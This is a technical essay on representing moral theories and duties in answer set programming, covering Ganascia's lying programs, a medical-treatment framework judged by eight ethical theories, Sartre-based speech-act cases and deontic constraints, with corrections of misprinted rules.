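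One can repair this by letting the host choose among the answers that aren't unjust:

```
1 {act(A) : answer(A), not unjust(A)} 1.
```

If this rule replaces the first rule and the two constraints, the question about drinks has two answer sets. The question about the friend has four, because both answers can now be just, in which case the host may give either one. The host still tells the truth in half of the four and lies in the other half, so Ganascia's result stands even though the program now allows a free option. The two answers still can't both be unjust, because the host can choose only an answer that isn't unjust.

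### What the printed rules need

The 2007 paper misprints the constraint against performing two acts. As printed, the constraint forbids two different facts of the form `action(P,G,A)`, when it should forbid two of the form `act(P,G,A)`. No rule derives a three-place `action`, so the printed constraint removes nothing. This leaves a combination in which both answers are just and the host both lies and tells the truth. Each answer then appears in two of the three remaining combinations, so the reported figure of one half for each answer depends on the correction.

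Ganascia (2015), in *Non-monotonic Resolution of Conflicts for Ethical Reasoning*, writes the constraint over `act` and gives a complete program. He now describes the approach as a form of utilitarianism, although the method is recognisably the same. The new listing also has an error. It declares the possible speech acts as "lie" and "true" but uses "truth" everywhere else. As printed, the program therefore doesn't treat telling the truth as an action, and everyone lies. With that word corrected, the program has four answer sets, as he reports, and the host tells the truth in two of them.

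There are four answer sets, although the host has only two possible answers, because the listing also includes Paul and Peter, who must each answer a question. Paul's true answer would lead to a murder, so he is in the same position as the host. Peter's would not, so he tells the truth. Two possibilities for the host and two for Paul make four. Larroque (2014), in *Simulation des raisonnements éthiques par logiques non-monotones*, a French review of this work, puts only one person in this predicament and reports two answer sets. The total therefore depends on who else is in the program, and someone who wants to know the host's options has to look only at the host's acts. Ganascia's "half of all the answer sets" in 2007 is safer than giving a total. In that program, murder is also on the list of actions and has its own loop between just and unjust, which doubles the number of answer sets without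 affecting what the host does.

The 2015 program also replaces the circular ranking with a tie between a lie and a murder. Two new predicates, `good` and `evil`, compare the available acts, and an act that is both enters the loop between just and unjust. Ganascia says such an act presents an ethical dilemma. The output looks like the evidence needed for the conflict reading, because every answer set now contains `good` and `evil` for both of the host's answers.

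The program doesn't pick out conflicts. The listing makes an act evil if some alternative's worst consequence is *not worse* than one of its own, and good by a similar test. Tea and coffee pass both tests, since neither is worse than the other. As printed, the program therefore makes them both good and evil and has two answer sets for them, just as it does for the lie and the murder. Yet the chapter's text gives acts that are all indifferent as an example of acts that are *neither* good nor evil.

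### Adding that a lie is better than a murder

To exclude denunciation, Ganascia adds one fact to the 2007 program:

```
better(lie,murder).
```

This withdraws `worse(lie,murder)`, which depended on the absence of that fact. Murder is still worse than the lie. The rules for the two answers now come out like this:

- **Truth.** It could be just only if some act had a worst consequence worse than murder, and none has. Murder is worse than the lie, so the truth is unjust.
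- **Lie.** It can be just, because murder is worse than the lie. It could be unjust only if the lie were worse than some act's worst consequence, and murder no longer qualifies.

In the one remaining answer set, the host lies. As is normal in a logic with default negation, the information the programmer added eliminated the answer set in which the host tells the truth.

If the program also lists harmless actions, as Ganascia's does, the loop for the lie remains. Lying is still worse than eating, for example, so there is still support for calling the lie unjust. But the truth is now unjust in any case, and the lie can't be unjust too, because the program requires the host to have an answer to give. So in the larger program, the preference and the requirement to answer together make the lie just.

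The 2015 version adds the same preference in the form `worse(murder, tell("I",lie))`. Ganascia correctly says that this removes all the answer sets in which "I" tell the truth. Two answer sets remain because the new fact covers only the host's lie, so the program still can't settle Paul's choice between his own lie and a murder. The preference applies to other people only if the programmer replaces the name with a variable.

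Ganascia writes that no general principle supplies such preferences, and that the added fact "has to be explicitly mentioned, without any justification". That seems right, and it limits what the program can contribute to the argument between Kant and Constant. Anyone who already believes that lying is better than abetting a murder will add the fact and get lying as the answer, but a Kantian could add `better(murder,lie)` instead and get telling the truth by the same reasoning. Ranking whole principles, with life above truthfulness, also settles the conflict, but someone has to supply that ranking too.

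Constant's theory seems to avoid the problem, because on his view the host owes the truth only to people who deserve it. Ganascia encodes this as a general principle with an exception:

```
principle(truth) :- not undeserving.
principle(lie)   :- undeserving.
undeserving      :- worst(truth,C), worse(C,lie).
```

The host now does whatever the applicable principle requires. Ganascia reports that lying is the only act left, even though nobody has specified that lying is better than denouncing someone.

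This is true, but the preference is still there, because Constant's exception settles the case only by favouring one side of the comparison. With the original values, a lie and a murder are each worse than the other. The third rule checks whether the murder is worse than the lie, but no rule checks the reverse. If a programmer wrote the exception the other way round, so that the host owed the truth whenever a lie was worse than the truth's worst consequence, the same values would make him betray his friend. With the tied values of 2015, murder isn't worse than the lie, so the exception never applies and he tells the truth.

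### What the host may will, and what he must do

Kant rejected this whole approach, since he wanted a formal test that required no prior list of good and bad things. The test is whether a person could will that everyone act on the same maxim. Ganascia's Kantian program guesses the host's maxim and then checks it:

```
will(host,truth) | -will(host,truth).
will(host,lie)   | -will(host,lie).
:- will(host,truth), will(host,lie).
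will(P,S)   :- person(P), will(host,S).
untrust(P)  :- will(P,lie).
trust(P)    :- person(P), not untrust(P).
ideal_world :- trust(P).
:- not ideal_world.
```

The vertical bar means "or", so each of the first two rules lets the host either adopt a maxim or reject it. The third line stops him from adopting both, and the fourth extends his maxim to everyone. The remaining rules require a world in which at least one person can be trusted.

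The program again has four guesses. The third line excludes the one in which the host adopts both maxims. If he adopts only the maxim of lying, everybody adopts it, nobody is trustworthy, and the last constraint removes the guess. In the two remaining guesses, he adopts either the maxim of telling the truth or neither maxim. Truth-telling therefore passes the test, but so far it is only permitted, because he could also have no maxim about answering.

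Telling the truth becomes a duty when we restore the rules about acting, which require the host to give an answer and to give the one he wills. The guess with no maxim then fails, leaving only the truth. The constraint about trust excludes lying and the requirement to answer excludes silence, but the program contains no moral reason for that requirement. If the host could shut the door, the same Kantian test would permit it.

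These rules correct the printed version, in which `ideal_world` follows from `not trust(P)`, so the world is ideal if there is somebody one *cannot* trust. If everybody tells the truth, no such person exists and the constraint removes the answer set, whereas if everybody lies, the world counts as ideal. The printed rules therefore make the host lie, which contradicts both the result Ganascia reports and his stated aim that one should be able to trust at least one person. The paper prints the rule in this form twice. Larroque directs readers to Ganascia's companion article, *Modeling Ethical Rules of Lying with Answer Set Programming* (2007), for the source code, but prints the rule without the stray "not" (he calls the predicate `possible_society`), which gives the intended result.

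A second error is that the rule extending the host's maxim to everyone uses the name `maxim_of_will`, while the other rules use `maxim_will`. As printed, the program therefore never extends his maxim to anyone else, which removes the universal part of Kant's test. Even with the trust rule corrected, he could adopt the maxim of lying, because everyone else would remain trustworthy.

Once both slips are fixed, the test is less severe than Kant's reputation suggests. Ganascia adds a rule that Peter lies whenever the truth could lead to a murder. Peter becomes untrustworthy, but the world still passes the test because one can trust other people. The host still can't accept a general right to lie. Ganascia also hopes to find conditions under which any acceptable system of maxims leaves at least one permitted decision.

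### When every answer is wrong

The host's two answers cannot both be wrong in any of these programs, because he must answer and can give only answers that pass the moral test. Later work by Ganascia's group rates what a person says without requiring that something pass. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) takes its example from Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which Falangists press the anarchist Pablo Ibbieta to give away a comrade, Ramon Gris. Pablo thinks that Ramon is hiding with relatives. In the paper's simplified version, he first says that Ramon is in Madrid, which is false and protects Ramon. When pressed again, he says that Ramon is in the cemetery. He means this as a lie too, but Ramon happens to be there, and the Falangists kill him.

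The formalized Kantian theory has two maxims, never to lie and never to enable a murder. An honest answer to the Falangists breaks the second and a lie breaks the first, so the theory forbids everything Pablo could say. Ganascia's 2007 program had to discard this combination. The conflict depends on the explicit assumption that Pablo has no better alternative, such as silence or evasion. Constant's theory permits both lies, since the Falangists don't deserve the truth.

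Consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, was harder to define precisely. *Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and Ganascia 2025), the group's slides from the previous year, included a version based on what Pablo expects. That version condemned the cemetery lie because Ramon dies, although Pablo didn't expect that. The 2026 comparison permits both lies under this version, but only the lie about Madrid if acts are judged by what actually happens.

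## Three risky treatments: eight moral theories judged inside one answer set

Bourgne and Ganascia had compared moral theories before, in a program they wrote with Fiona Berreby that has only one answer set. An earlier program by the three, in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia 2015), could have several. It encoded the trolley problem, in which a train is about to kill five workmen. The agent can switch the train to a side track, where it will kill one person, or push an onlooker off a bridge into its path, which will kill him and stop the train.

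They judge both acts by the *doctrine of double effect*, which sets conditions for doing something that has both a good and a bad effect. The act must not be bad in itself, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, the agent must intend only the good effect, and the good must be at least as great as the bad. With shorter names, two rules turn this test into a choice:

```
1 {occurs(push); occurs(switch)} 1.
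:- occurs(A), impermissible(A).
```

The constraint leaves only answer sets in which the agent's act is permissible. Pushing is ruled out because the onlooker's death is the means of saving the five. The death on the side track saves nobody, since the five are safe once the train leaves their track. So the only remaining answer set is the one in which she uses the switch. Berreby and colleagues note that the method can leave zero, one or several answer sets, each representing a permissible act.

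This works because the doctrine judges each act on its own. *Act utilitarianism* permits an act only if no alternative has better consequences overall, so it has to compare acts. But here pushing and switching occur in different answer sets, and a rule can't refer to anything outside its own answer set.

### Three simulations in one answer set

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, put all the acts into one answer set and label each with the simulation in which it takes place. Their example is a doctor who considers three treatments. In simplified form, the simulations look like this:

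```
does(sim1, give(alpha)).
does(sim2, give(beta)).
does(sim3, give(gamma)).
```

Statements about what happens next carry the same labels, so the doctor can give a different treatment in each simulation without contradiction.

The program has four parts. An action model determines which events follow each act, and a causal model identifies which of those events the act causes. Neither contains any moral assumptions. A model of the Good then classifies events as good or bad and assigns them weights, and a model of the Right applies the moral theories.

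The verdicts are atoms of the form `per(theory,act)` for permissible and `imp(theory,act)` for impermissible. With shorter names, these are the rules for act utilitarianism:

```
imp(actUti,A) :- weight(A,N), weight(B,M), N < M.
per(actUti,A) :- act(A), not imp(actUti,A).
```

The weight of an act is the good it causes minus the bad. The first rule forbids any act that weighs less than another, and the second permits every act that the first doesn't forbid. The other theories follow the same pattern, so an act is always permitted by default unless it is forbidden.

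The verdicts don't create additional answer sets because `per` depends on the absence of `imp`, but `imp` never depends on the absence of `per`. Ganascia's rules for just and unjust answers, by contrast, formed an even loop. The rules about events are circular, since what occurs depends on what holds and what holds depends on what occurred. But each pass around the circle goes back to an earlier moment, so no atom depends on its own absence.

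Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, in *Cadre déclaratif modulaire d’évaluation d’actions selon différents principes éthiques*, a longer French version published in 2018, confirm that the code has a single answer set and add that, with small changes in syntax, it could in theory run in Prolog, an older logic programming language. They also explain that if two events each had priority over the other, each would occur unless the other did, and the program would have an answer set for each order of events. Those answer sets would represent uncertainty about what happens rather than a choice between acts.

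The French version also discusses using a choice rule to pick the treatment, as the trolley program did. Each treatment would then have its own answer set, so the later parts of the program couldn't compare the treatments. The programmer would have to rename the simulations and merge the results before applying the theories.

The options reading fails for the 2017 program. Its only answer set contains all three treatments, one in each simulation, so on that reading the doctor would have to give all three. Brave and cautious consequences are also the same, since there is only one answer set. Only the `per` atoms show what the doctor may do.

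### The verdicts on the three treatments

The doctor is choosing a treatment for 100 patients whose disease is hard to live with. Treatment Gamma cures 20 of them directly. It cures another 30 only because they receive organs from the 30 patients it kills.

| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged | Weight by helpfulness | Weight by right to life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | -5 | 60 |
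| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The last two columns use different definitions of the good. The first defines it as helpfulness, so the weight is the number of patients cured minus the number killed, and patients left unchanged don't affect it. The second defines it as respect for the right to life. Berreby and colleagues count an event as good in relation to a right if it involves people and doesn't violate the right. Patients left unchanged therefore count as much as patients cured, and the weight is the number of survivors minus the number of dead.

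The eight theories give these verdicts:

| Theory | Forbids a treatment if | Permitted, by helpfulness | Permitted, by right to life |
|---|---|---|---|
| No purely harmful acts | it has bad consequences and no good ones | all three | all three |
| Least bad consequence | its worst consequence is worse than another treatment's worst | Alpha | Alpha |
| Benefits versus costs | its weight is negative | Beta, Gamma | all three |
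| Act utilitarianism | another treatment weighs more | Gamma | Alpha |
| Rule utilitarianism | the acts that fall under the same rule have a negative total weight | all three | all three |
| Code of conduct | it causes a killing | none | none |
| Kant's formula of the end in itself | it affects people in a way that isn't its aim | none | none |
| Double effect | it is bad in itself, a bad effect produces a good one, or its weight is negative | Beta | Alpha, Beta |

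Changing the good switches act utilitarianism's verdict from Gamma to Alpha. With 100 patients and *k* deaths, the weight by right to life is (100 - *k*) - *k*, or 100 - 2*k*, so the number of cures makes no difference. Alpha also becomes permissible under double effect because its weight is no longer negative, but Gamma remains impermissible because its deaths still supply the organs.

A right to life probably shouldn't work this way, since a treatment that leaves someone exactly as he was does him no good. The French version drops this definition. In it, Berreby and colleagues say that an event isn't good just because it doesn't violate a right, and that it must also restore what the right protects or prevent something bad.

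Rule utilitarianism permits Alpha by helpfulness only because all three treatments fall under one rule, "uncertain cures", whose total weight is 20. Gamma's benefits therefore make up for Alpha's harm. The French version puts Alpha under a different rule from the other two, based on whether researchers have tested the treatments on animals. Alpha's rule then has a weight of -5, and the theory forbids Alpha.

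One verdict in the table depends on correcting a mismatched label in the printed rules. The last condition of double effect is supposed to forbid whatever the principle of benefits versus costs forbids, but it refers to prohibitions labelled `benefitsCosts`, while the principle's own rule uses the label `benCosts`. No rule derives the first label, so the condition never applies, and the program permits Alpha under double effect even though Alpha kills more patients than it cures. The French version has the same mismatch, with `benC` as the principle's label. In the published verdict tables, Alpha is forbidden, as the doctrine requires.

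This slip shows the risk of treating permission as a default, and the rule "walk if *not* train" carries the same risk. A missing fact or a misspelt label removes a prohibition, and the act becomes permissible without any warning.

### When a theory permits nothing

The code of conduct and the Kantian rule forbid all three treatments. If these verdicts fed a constraint like the one in the trolley program, there would be no answer set. In the 2017 design the answer set is still there, and it also contains the other six theories' verdicts. The impasse appears only as a lack of atoms such as `per(conduct,give(alpha))`. A programmer who wants to see it directly can add two rules:

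```
permits_some(J) :- per(J,A).
blocked(J)      :- theory(J), not permits_some(J).
```

With a `theory` fact for each of the eight theories, the answer set would contain `blocked(conduct)` and `blocked(kant)`.

A moral dilemma requires two duties that the agent can't fulfil together, so being blocked isn't enough. The code of conduct contains a duty not to kill but no duty to treat the patients. A doctor who may refuse all three treatments can therefore obey the code. The list of permitted acts is empty because "give nothing" isn't one of the options.

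Suppose we add it as a fourth treatment that leaves all 100 patients unchanged. By helpfulness its weight is 0, and the verdicts change as follows:

- The code of conduct permits it, because it kills nobody.
- The principle of the least bad consequence now permits only this option, because each of the others kills someone. Alpha loses its permission although nothing about Alpha has changed.
- Act utilitarianism still permits only Gamma, since 20 is more than 0.
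- The Kantian rule, surprisingly, still forbids everything.

The Kantian result comes from the program's rule that an act is impermissible if it causes an event that involves people and isn't the act's aim. The program counts being left unchanged as such an event, and the aim of every treatment is to cure. The rule would therefore forbid even a harmless treatment that cured 99 patients and left one unchanged. But Kant's formula forbids using people *merely as a means*, and nobody uses the hundredth patient for anything. The French version limits the rule to events that are bad for someone, which makes giving nothing permissible.

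Under the 2017 definition of the right to life, giving no treatment has the highest weight, 100, because everyone survives. Under act utilitarianism, the doctor should therefore treat nobody.

The trolley problem has the same gap. The 2015 choice rule requires the agent to push or switch. In the French version, which changes the numbers so that switching kills two people and pushing kills one, the ban on killing forbids both acts. An agent who accepts that ban would presumably do nothing, but the program doesn't include that option.

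Theories that weigh harms and benefits can block every option, just as strict prohibitions can. In the French version, each of Gamma's transplants also violates a second value, respect for the dead, which lowers Gamma's weight from 20 to -10. Beta and Gamma fall under one rule in that version, so the rule's total weight is now 5 - 10 = -5, and rule utilitarianism forbids all three options, including Alpha. Few people would call this a tragic dilemma, since the result is that every available policy does more harm than good, which is a reason to look for another policy.

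### When two treatments are equally good

Berreby and colleagues divide the theories into those that judge each act by itself and those that compare acts, namely least bad consequence, act utilitarianism and rule utilitarianism. They say that the comparative theories choose the best option and so yield "a unique permissible action", but they make an exception for rule utilitarianism, because all the acts under a rule are permitted or forbidden together.

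The claim isn't true of the other two either. Suppose that Beta cured 45 patients instead of 30, still killed 25 and left 30 unchanged. Its weight by helpfulness would be 20, the same as Gamma's. The rule for act utilitarianism forbids an act only if its weight is *strictly* less than another's:

- Alpha: -5 is less than 20, so the rule forbids it.
- Beta: 20 isn't less than 20, so the rule doesn't apply and Beta is permissible.
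- Gamma: the same comparison makes Gamma permissible.

The answer set now contains `per(actUti,give(beta))` and `per(actUti,give(gamma))`. The doctor may give either, so both are options in the ordinary sense, but there is still only one answer set.

Berreby and colleagues accept this point in the French version. They say that a theory that selects the best act always permits at least one act, and can permit several if they tie. Theories that set a fixed standard can reject every act. Rule utilitarianism belongs with the second kind, even though it depends on the other acts, because its only test is whether a total is negative.

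In their revised medical case, they divide the patients into 20 groups of five and treat each group's death as a separate event. The worst consequence of each treatment is then the death of five people, so the three treatments tie and the principle of the least bad consequence permits them all. If the programmer adds up the deaths instead, only Alpha passes. Whether the doctor has a choice can therefore depend on how finely the programmer divides the events.

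The framework stops at these assessments and leaves the decision to other software. One way to add a decision is a choice rule over the permitted acts:

```
1 {do(A) : per(actUti,A)} 1.
```

In the tied case this gives two answer sets, one in which the doctor gives Beta and one in which she gives Gamma. These are correctly read as permissible options, because earlier rules determine which acts are permissible. If the rule used the code of conduct instead, there would be no act to choose, and the program would have no answer set.

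### Eight verdicts and no decision

The program has 24 verdicts, one for each theory and treatment, but no rule for combining them, and simple rules don't work well. No treatment satisfies all eight theories, since two forbid everything. The other six don't agree on a treatment either, because the least bad consequence theory, applied to helpfulness, permits only Alpha, while act utilitarianism permits only Gamma. Requiring approval from at least one theory permits all three treatments. Counting votes gives Alpha three and Beta and Gamma four each, but these totals depend on how many versions of utilitarianism the programmer included.

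The French version calls one theory more demanding than another if, in every case, the second permits every act that the first permits. Double effect is thus more demanding than benefits versus costs, which is more demanding than the ban on purely harmful acts. (With the label mismatch, the first relation fails, because double effect permits Alpha and benefits versus costs doesn't.) So adding the other two theories to double effect rules out no further acts. But this ordering doesn't resolve real disagreements between theories, such as the one between act utilitarianism and double effect about Gamma. To decide such cases, the programmer would have to rank the principles.

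### Pablo's decisions as separate answer sets

The clingo program by Icard and colleagues about Pablo and the Falangists also reports rival verdicts without combining them, but it uses answer sets differently, with each one representing a decision open to Pablo. In one answer set he stays silent, and in another he names Madrid and then escapes while the Falangists go to check. A decision is included because Pablo *can* make it, whether or not any theory permits it, so we can't infer what he may do from the number of answer sets.

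Under some of the theories, the program can evaluate a decision on its own. A lie breaks the maxim of honesty whatever else Pablo might have said, so the program can judge it as soon as it generates the decision. Icard and colleagues call this *local* evaluation. Consequentialism needs *global* evaluation, which compares the decision with the alternatives, so they add a layer that represents the alternative situations explicitly. The same need to compare alternatives led Berreby and colleagues to use simulations.

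The program assigns -4 to a killing and -3 to other serious harm. Pablo believes that Ramon is at his family's house, so he expects an honest answer to cost -4. He expects the cemetery lie to cost -3, because the Falangists will find nobody there and punish him. If he names Madrid and escapes, he expects no harm. Consequentialism based on his expectations therefore permits only naming Madrid and escaping. In the version of the paper's analysis where each utterance is judged separately and Pablo can neither escape nor stay silent, the same theory permits both lies. As in the doctor's case, adding an option makes another one impermissible.

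Silence also resolves Pablo's Kantian dilemma. If he says nothing, he doesn't lie and gives the Falangists no information that could lead them to Ramon. Silence breaks neither maxim and is permissible under the paper's rules, though the Falangists may harm him for it. So the Kantian dilemma in *The Wall*, like the one in the medical case, depends on what the agent can refuse to do.

The verdicts also depend on whether the program evaluates the lies together or separately. In the 2025 slides, Icard and colleagues added up the actual consequences of both lies and found both impermissible. The 2026 version evaluates each lie separately, so it can permit the lie about Madrid.

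Icard and colleagues test their theories by changing one assumption at a time while keeping the rules fixed. In one variant, the person asking is a friend of Pablo's with a private motive to kill Ramon, rather than a Falangist. Pablo again says that Ramon is in the cemetery. The paper's two versions of Constant's theory agreed about the Falangists but disagree here. The first excuses a lie only if the listener has forfeited the right to the truth, as a murderer does. The friend isn't a murderer by nature, so this version forbids the lie. The second permits it because honesty would have worse consequences.

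## Duties as strict constraints: programs with no answer set

In the programs by Berreby's and Icard's groups, an act that breaks a duty still appears in an answer set, along with a verdict against it. Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling (Deontic) Modal Operators With the s(CASP) Goal-directed Predicated Answer Set Programming*, use duties to eliminate answer sets instead. They treat each answer set as a possible world and turn deontic statements into strict constraints:

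| Statement | Constraint | Worlds it discards |
|---|---|---|
| p is obligatory | `:- not p.` | those without p |
| p is forbidden | `:- not -p.` | those without -p |
| p is permitted | `:- -p.` | those with -p |

The first two rows follow standard deontic logic, where an obligatory act occurs in every ideal world. Gupta and colleagues think that treating duties as constraints also solves a puzzle Jørgen Jørgensen raised in 1937. Commands are neither true nor false, yet people seem to draw valid inferences from them. A constraint doesn't have to be true or false, because it only determines which worlds are acceptable.

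A constraint can't add anything to an answer set, so a program that consists only of `:- not go.` has no answer set. The programmer also has to list what the agent could do. In s(CASP), the solver that Gupta and colleagues use, the programmer does this by declaring an act *abducible*, which creates an even loop with the act on one side. The choice rule `{go}.` has the same effect.

They reject the default rule `go :- not -go.`, which resembles the rules for Sartre's student. Suppose Jones ought to visit his neighbours, and we know only that he has told them he is coming. The default rule implies that he goes, but a duty to go is no evidence that he does. This objection does not apply to Horty's account because his extensions contain what an agent ought to do, not predictions about what he will do.

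### Why the answer sets disappear

Here are the student's two duties as strict constraints:

```
{join; stay}.
:- join, stay.
:- not join.
:- not stay.
```

The choice rule allows four selections, and the constraints discard all of them. Joining alone breaches the duty to stay, staying alone breaches the duty to join, doing neither breaches both, and doing both is impossible.

 Joining alone breaches the duty to stay, staying alone breaches the duty to join, doing neither breaches both, and doing both is impossible.

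Gupta and colleagues say that their translation satisfies the axiom that obligations never conflict, because no answer set contains both p and -p. But the student's program still contains both duties, and it satisfies the axiom only in the sense that it has no answer set.

Programs can lose all their answer sets for other reasons too:

| Program | Cause |
|---|---|
| `{pay}. broke. :- broke, pay. :- not pay.` | An impossible duty: a debtor has gambled away the money he owes. |
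| `1 {push; switch} 1. :- push. :- switch.` | A missing option: the agent can't do nothing. |
| `{kill}. :- not -kill.` | A coding error: nothing ever derives `-kill`. |
| `{go}. -go. :- not go.` | A plain breach: Jones ought to go and doesn't. |

The coding error is easy to make because the choice rule leaves out `kill` when the agent doesn't kill but doesn't add `-kill`, which this translation of the ban requires. The ban therefore removes the world where the agent doesn't kill as well as the one where it does. Adding `-kill :- not kill.` fixes the program.

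Ordinary breaches of duty are more troubling, because people often break their duties, and a program that represents duties as strict constraints can't describe a world in which someone does.

### Finding the cause

One way to find out what went wrong is to make the duties weak constraints and leave everything else strict:

```
{join; stay}.
:- join, stay.
:~ not join. [1@1,join]
:~ not stay. [1@1,stay]
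```

Joining and staying each have a penalty of 1 and doing neither has a penalty of 2, so there are two optimal answer sets, and in each the student breaches one duty. Without the extra terms `join` and `stay`, the two violations would count as one, and abandoning both mother and country would also be optimal. The constraint against doing both has to remain strict because it describes what is possible. If it were weak and also had a penalty of 1, doing both would be optimal too, which is impossible for the student.

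The same change affects the programs in the table differently:

- The debtor has one answer set, in which he breaches his only duty. No second duty is involved, so this isn't a conflict.
- Jones also has one answer set and one breach. The costs don't show whether he couldn't go or didn't bother. The programmer has to know whether `-go` records a circumstance or a decision.
- The ban on killing has two optimal answer sets, and the agent breaches it whether he kills or not, which points to an error.
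- Pushing and switching each cost 1, exactly like the student's two acts. Nothing in the output reveals that the programmer forgot an option.

If the program still has no answer set after this change, the cause is something other than the duties, perhaps an unintended odd loop or contradictory facts.

Another method is to look for a *minimal conflicting set*, a set of constraints that no answer set satisfies together, although removing any one of them would leave an answer set. If we hold the facts fixed, the student's set consists of his two duties. The debtor's contains only the duty to pay. Such a set can have more than two members. If someone has made three promises and has time to keep any two but not all three, checking the promises in pairs reveals no conflict. The minimal conflicting set contains all three promises and leaves out any unrelated duty that she can still fulfil.

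Solvers can search for conflicting sets like these. LPNMR's *Program for Friday, September 11th* (2026), the schedule of a logic programming conference, includes a paper that uses such sets to explain Sudoku solutions in steps simple enough for a person to check. The paper's method assigns a weight to each possible conflicting set and looks for one with the lowest weight.

In a moral program, the search should vary only the constraints, because removing a constraint can restore answer sets but never eliminate them. Deleting an ordinary rule can eliminate them. For example, in a program with the odd loop `a :- not a.`, deleting the fact `a.` can eliminate the last answer set. A search that deletes ordinary rules may therefore identify the wrong ones as the cause of the inconsistency.

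### Duties that lapse

Gupta and colleagues' remedy for broken duties is to replace the strict constraint with an odd loop. Here is the debtor again:

```
{pay}.
broke :- not pay, not broke.
:- broke, pay.
broke.
```

The odd loop would eliminate every world in which the debtor doesn't pay if nothing else supported `broke`. But `broke` is a fact, so the loop has no effect and {broke} is the only answer set. The duty has lapsed because he can't fulfil it, as "ought implies can" requires. He may still have done wrong if he gambled away his creditor's money, but the answer set doesn't represent that.

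Their main example is a puzzle by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm:

1. Jones ought to go to help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them.
4. He doesn't go.

In standard deontic logic, the first two statements imply that Jones ought to tell them, and the last two imply that he ought not to. The two conclusions contradict the axiom that obligations never conflict, although the four statements seem consistent. Gupta and colleagues write:

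```
-go :- not go, not -go.
:- go, not tell.
:- -go, not -tell.
-go.
```

Gupta and colleagues also declare `go`, `-go`, `tell` and `-tell` abducible. The answer set is {-go, -tell}, in which Jones stays at home and doesn't tell anyone he is coming. The fact `-go` cancels the duty to go, and the constraint that requires him to tell applies only if he goes, so the contradiction doesn't arise. The second and third statements have different logical forms in standard deontic logic, but Gupta and colleagues translate both into the same kind of constraint.

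Without the last line, nothing settles whether Jones goes. Going and telling may each be true, false or undecided, which gives nine combinations. The odd loop removes the three in which going is undecided. Only two of the remaining six are answer sets: {go, tell}, in which he goes and tells, and {-go, -tell}, in which he does neither.

Gupta and colleagues call both worlds admissible, but in {-go, -tell} Jones breaches his first duty even though he could have gone. The odd loop only requires the program to settle whether he goes, and staying at home settles it. An accepted answer set therefore need not be permissible. Reading the two answer sets as two options would imply that Jones may ignore his neighbours as long as he doesn't tell them he is coming.

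They contrast their approach, in which inappropriate worlds "get 'killed'", with methods that rank possible worlds. Here the inappropriate world remains, and a ranking would help. If `:~ not go. [1@1]` replaces the odd loop, {go, tell} has a penalty of 0 and is the only optimal answer set. Adding the fact `-go` leaves {-go, -tell}, with a penalty of 1. Hatschka and colleagues rank worlds this way.

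### Excuses and breaches

In a more explicit variant of the program, Gupta and colleagues derive the atom `ignore_obligation` whenever Jones doesn't go. This at least marks the world in which he breaches his duty, but it does so whether or not he has a good excuse.

Their longer example does distinguish excuses. Jones borrows Smith's car and ought to return it by noon with about the same battery charge. Being sick excuses lateness, being broke excuses a low battery, and wrecking the car excuses everything. If Jones falls sick at 8 and returns the car at 14, the program has an answer set containing `fail_to_return_by_noon`. If we delete the sickness, nothing else supports that atom, so the odd loop eliminates the answer set. The program therefore can't represent a borrower who is late without an accepted excuse, such as one who overslept.

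The programmer therefore has to choose what cancels a duty. If any failure to fulfil the duty cancels it, as in Jones's visit, it rules out nothing that Jones might decide to do. If only listed excuses cancel it, the program has no answer set when someone breaches the duty without one.

One can avoid this choice by recording the duty and the breach separately. *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) does this in a logic that extends answer set programming with statements such as "p is obligatory" and "p is forbidden". It defines an obligation as violated when p is obligatory and false. An act can even be both obligatory and forbidden in the same answer set, provided the agent has already done it or definitely not done it, so that one of the two norms is violated. If neither is the case, the conflict eliminates the answer set.

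Gupta and colleagues find this unnatural. They discuss an earlier program by Cabalar, Ciabattoni and van der Torre (2023) that uses the same idea. Its rules are that a cottage must have no fence, that any fence must be white, and that a cottage by the sea must have a fence. If a seaside cottage has no fence, the program still has an answer set, in which the fence is both obligatory and forbidden. Gupta and colleagues object that being by the sea and having no fence should be incompatible, since a cottage by the sea must have a fence.

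The objection isn't convincing, since a seaside cottage can lack a fence, and its owner has then broken a rule. Gupta and colleagues themselves say that "if p is obligatory, then p" is false, because people violate obligations. The double verdict on the fence may still look odd, but it shows that the owner broke the rule.

### Sartre's student in the appendix

Gupta and colleagues apply their remedy to Sartre's student in an appendix:

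```
join :- not stay, not join.
stay :- not join, not stay.
:- stay, join.
```

If `join` and `stay` are abducible, there are two worlds, one where he joins and one where he stays. Gupta and colleagues count this as resolving the dilemma because each act cancels the duty to do the other.

But the two odd loops have the same conditions, "not stay" and "not join", in a different order. Each eliminates only the world in which he does neither, so we can delete the rule that represents the duty to his mother without changing the answer sets. The program is equivalent to `1 {join; stay} 1.`, which has the same form as a rule for a free choice between tea and coffee.

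Suppose again that his mother moves to London, so that he can do both. Deleting the last line of the appendix's program gives three answer sets, in which he only joins, only stays, or does both. In the same case, the default program from Horty's approach had a single answer set in which he did both, as two separate duties would require. The appendix's program requires only that he do at least one, so it encodes the disjunctive account, on which his only duty was ever to join or stay. That is a respectable position, but the translation started from two separate duties and replaces them without argument.

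In Soldà and colleagues' logic, we can write that he ought to join and ought to stay, and that a duty to do either makes the other forbidden. Until he acts, each act is both obligatory and forbidden and there is no answer set, which represents the unresolved conflict. Once he joins and doesn't stay, there is an answer set, and it still contains his violated duty to stay.

That logic has the opposite weakness, because it can't express the disjunctive account. It treats "he ought to join or stay" as equivalent to "he ought to join, or he ought to stay", so he always has one definite duty. A paper in the LPNMR programme presents a successor that avoids this equivalence and still tolerates a conflict once the agent has violated one of the norms.

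### Why a constraint can't state a permission

An act is permitted if refraining from it isn't obligatory. Gupta and colleagues translate a negation in front of a deontic operator as default negation. Permission to do p therefore becomes `not -p`, which the constraint `:- -p.` enforces.

Try this on a student who may join the Free French but doesn't have to:

```
1 {join; -join} 1.
:- -join.
```

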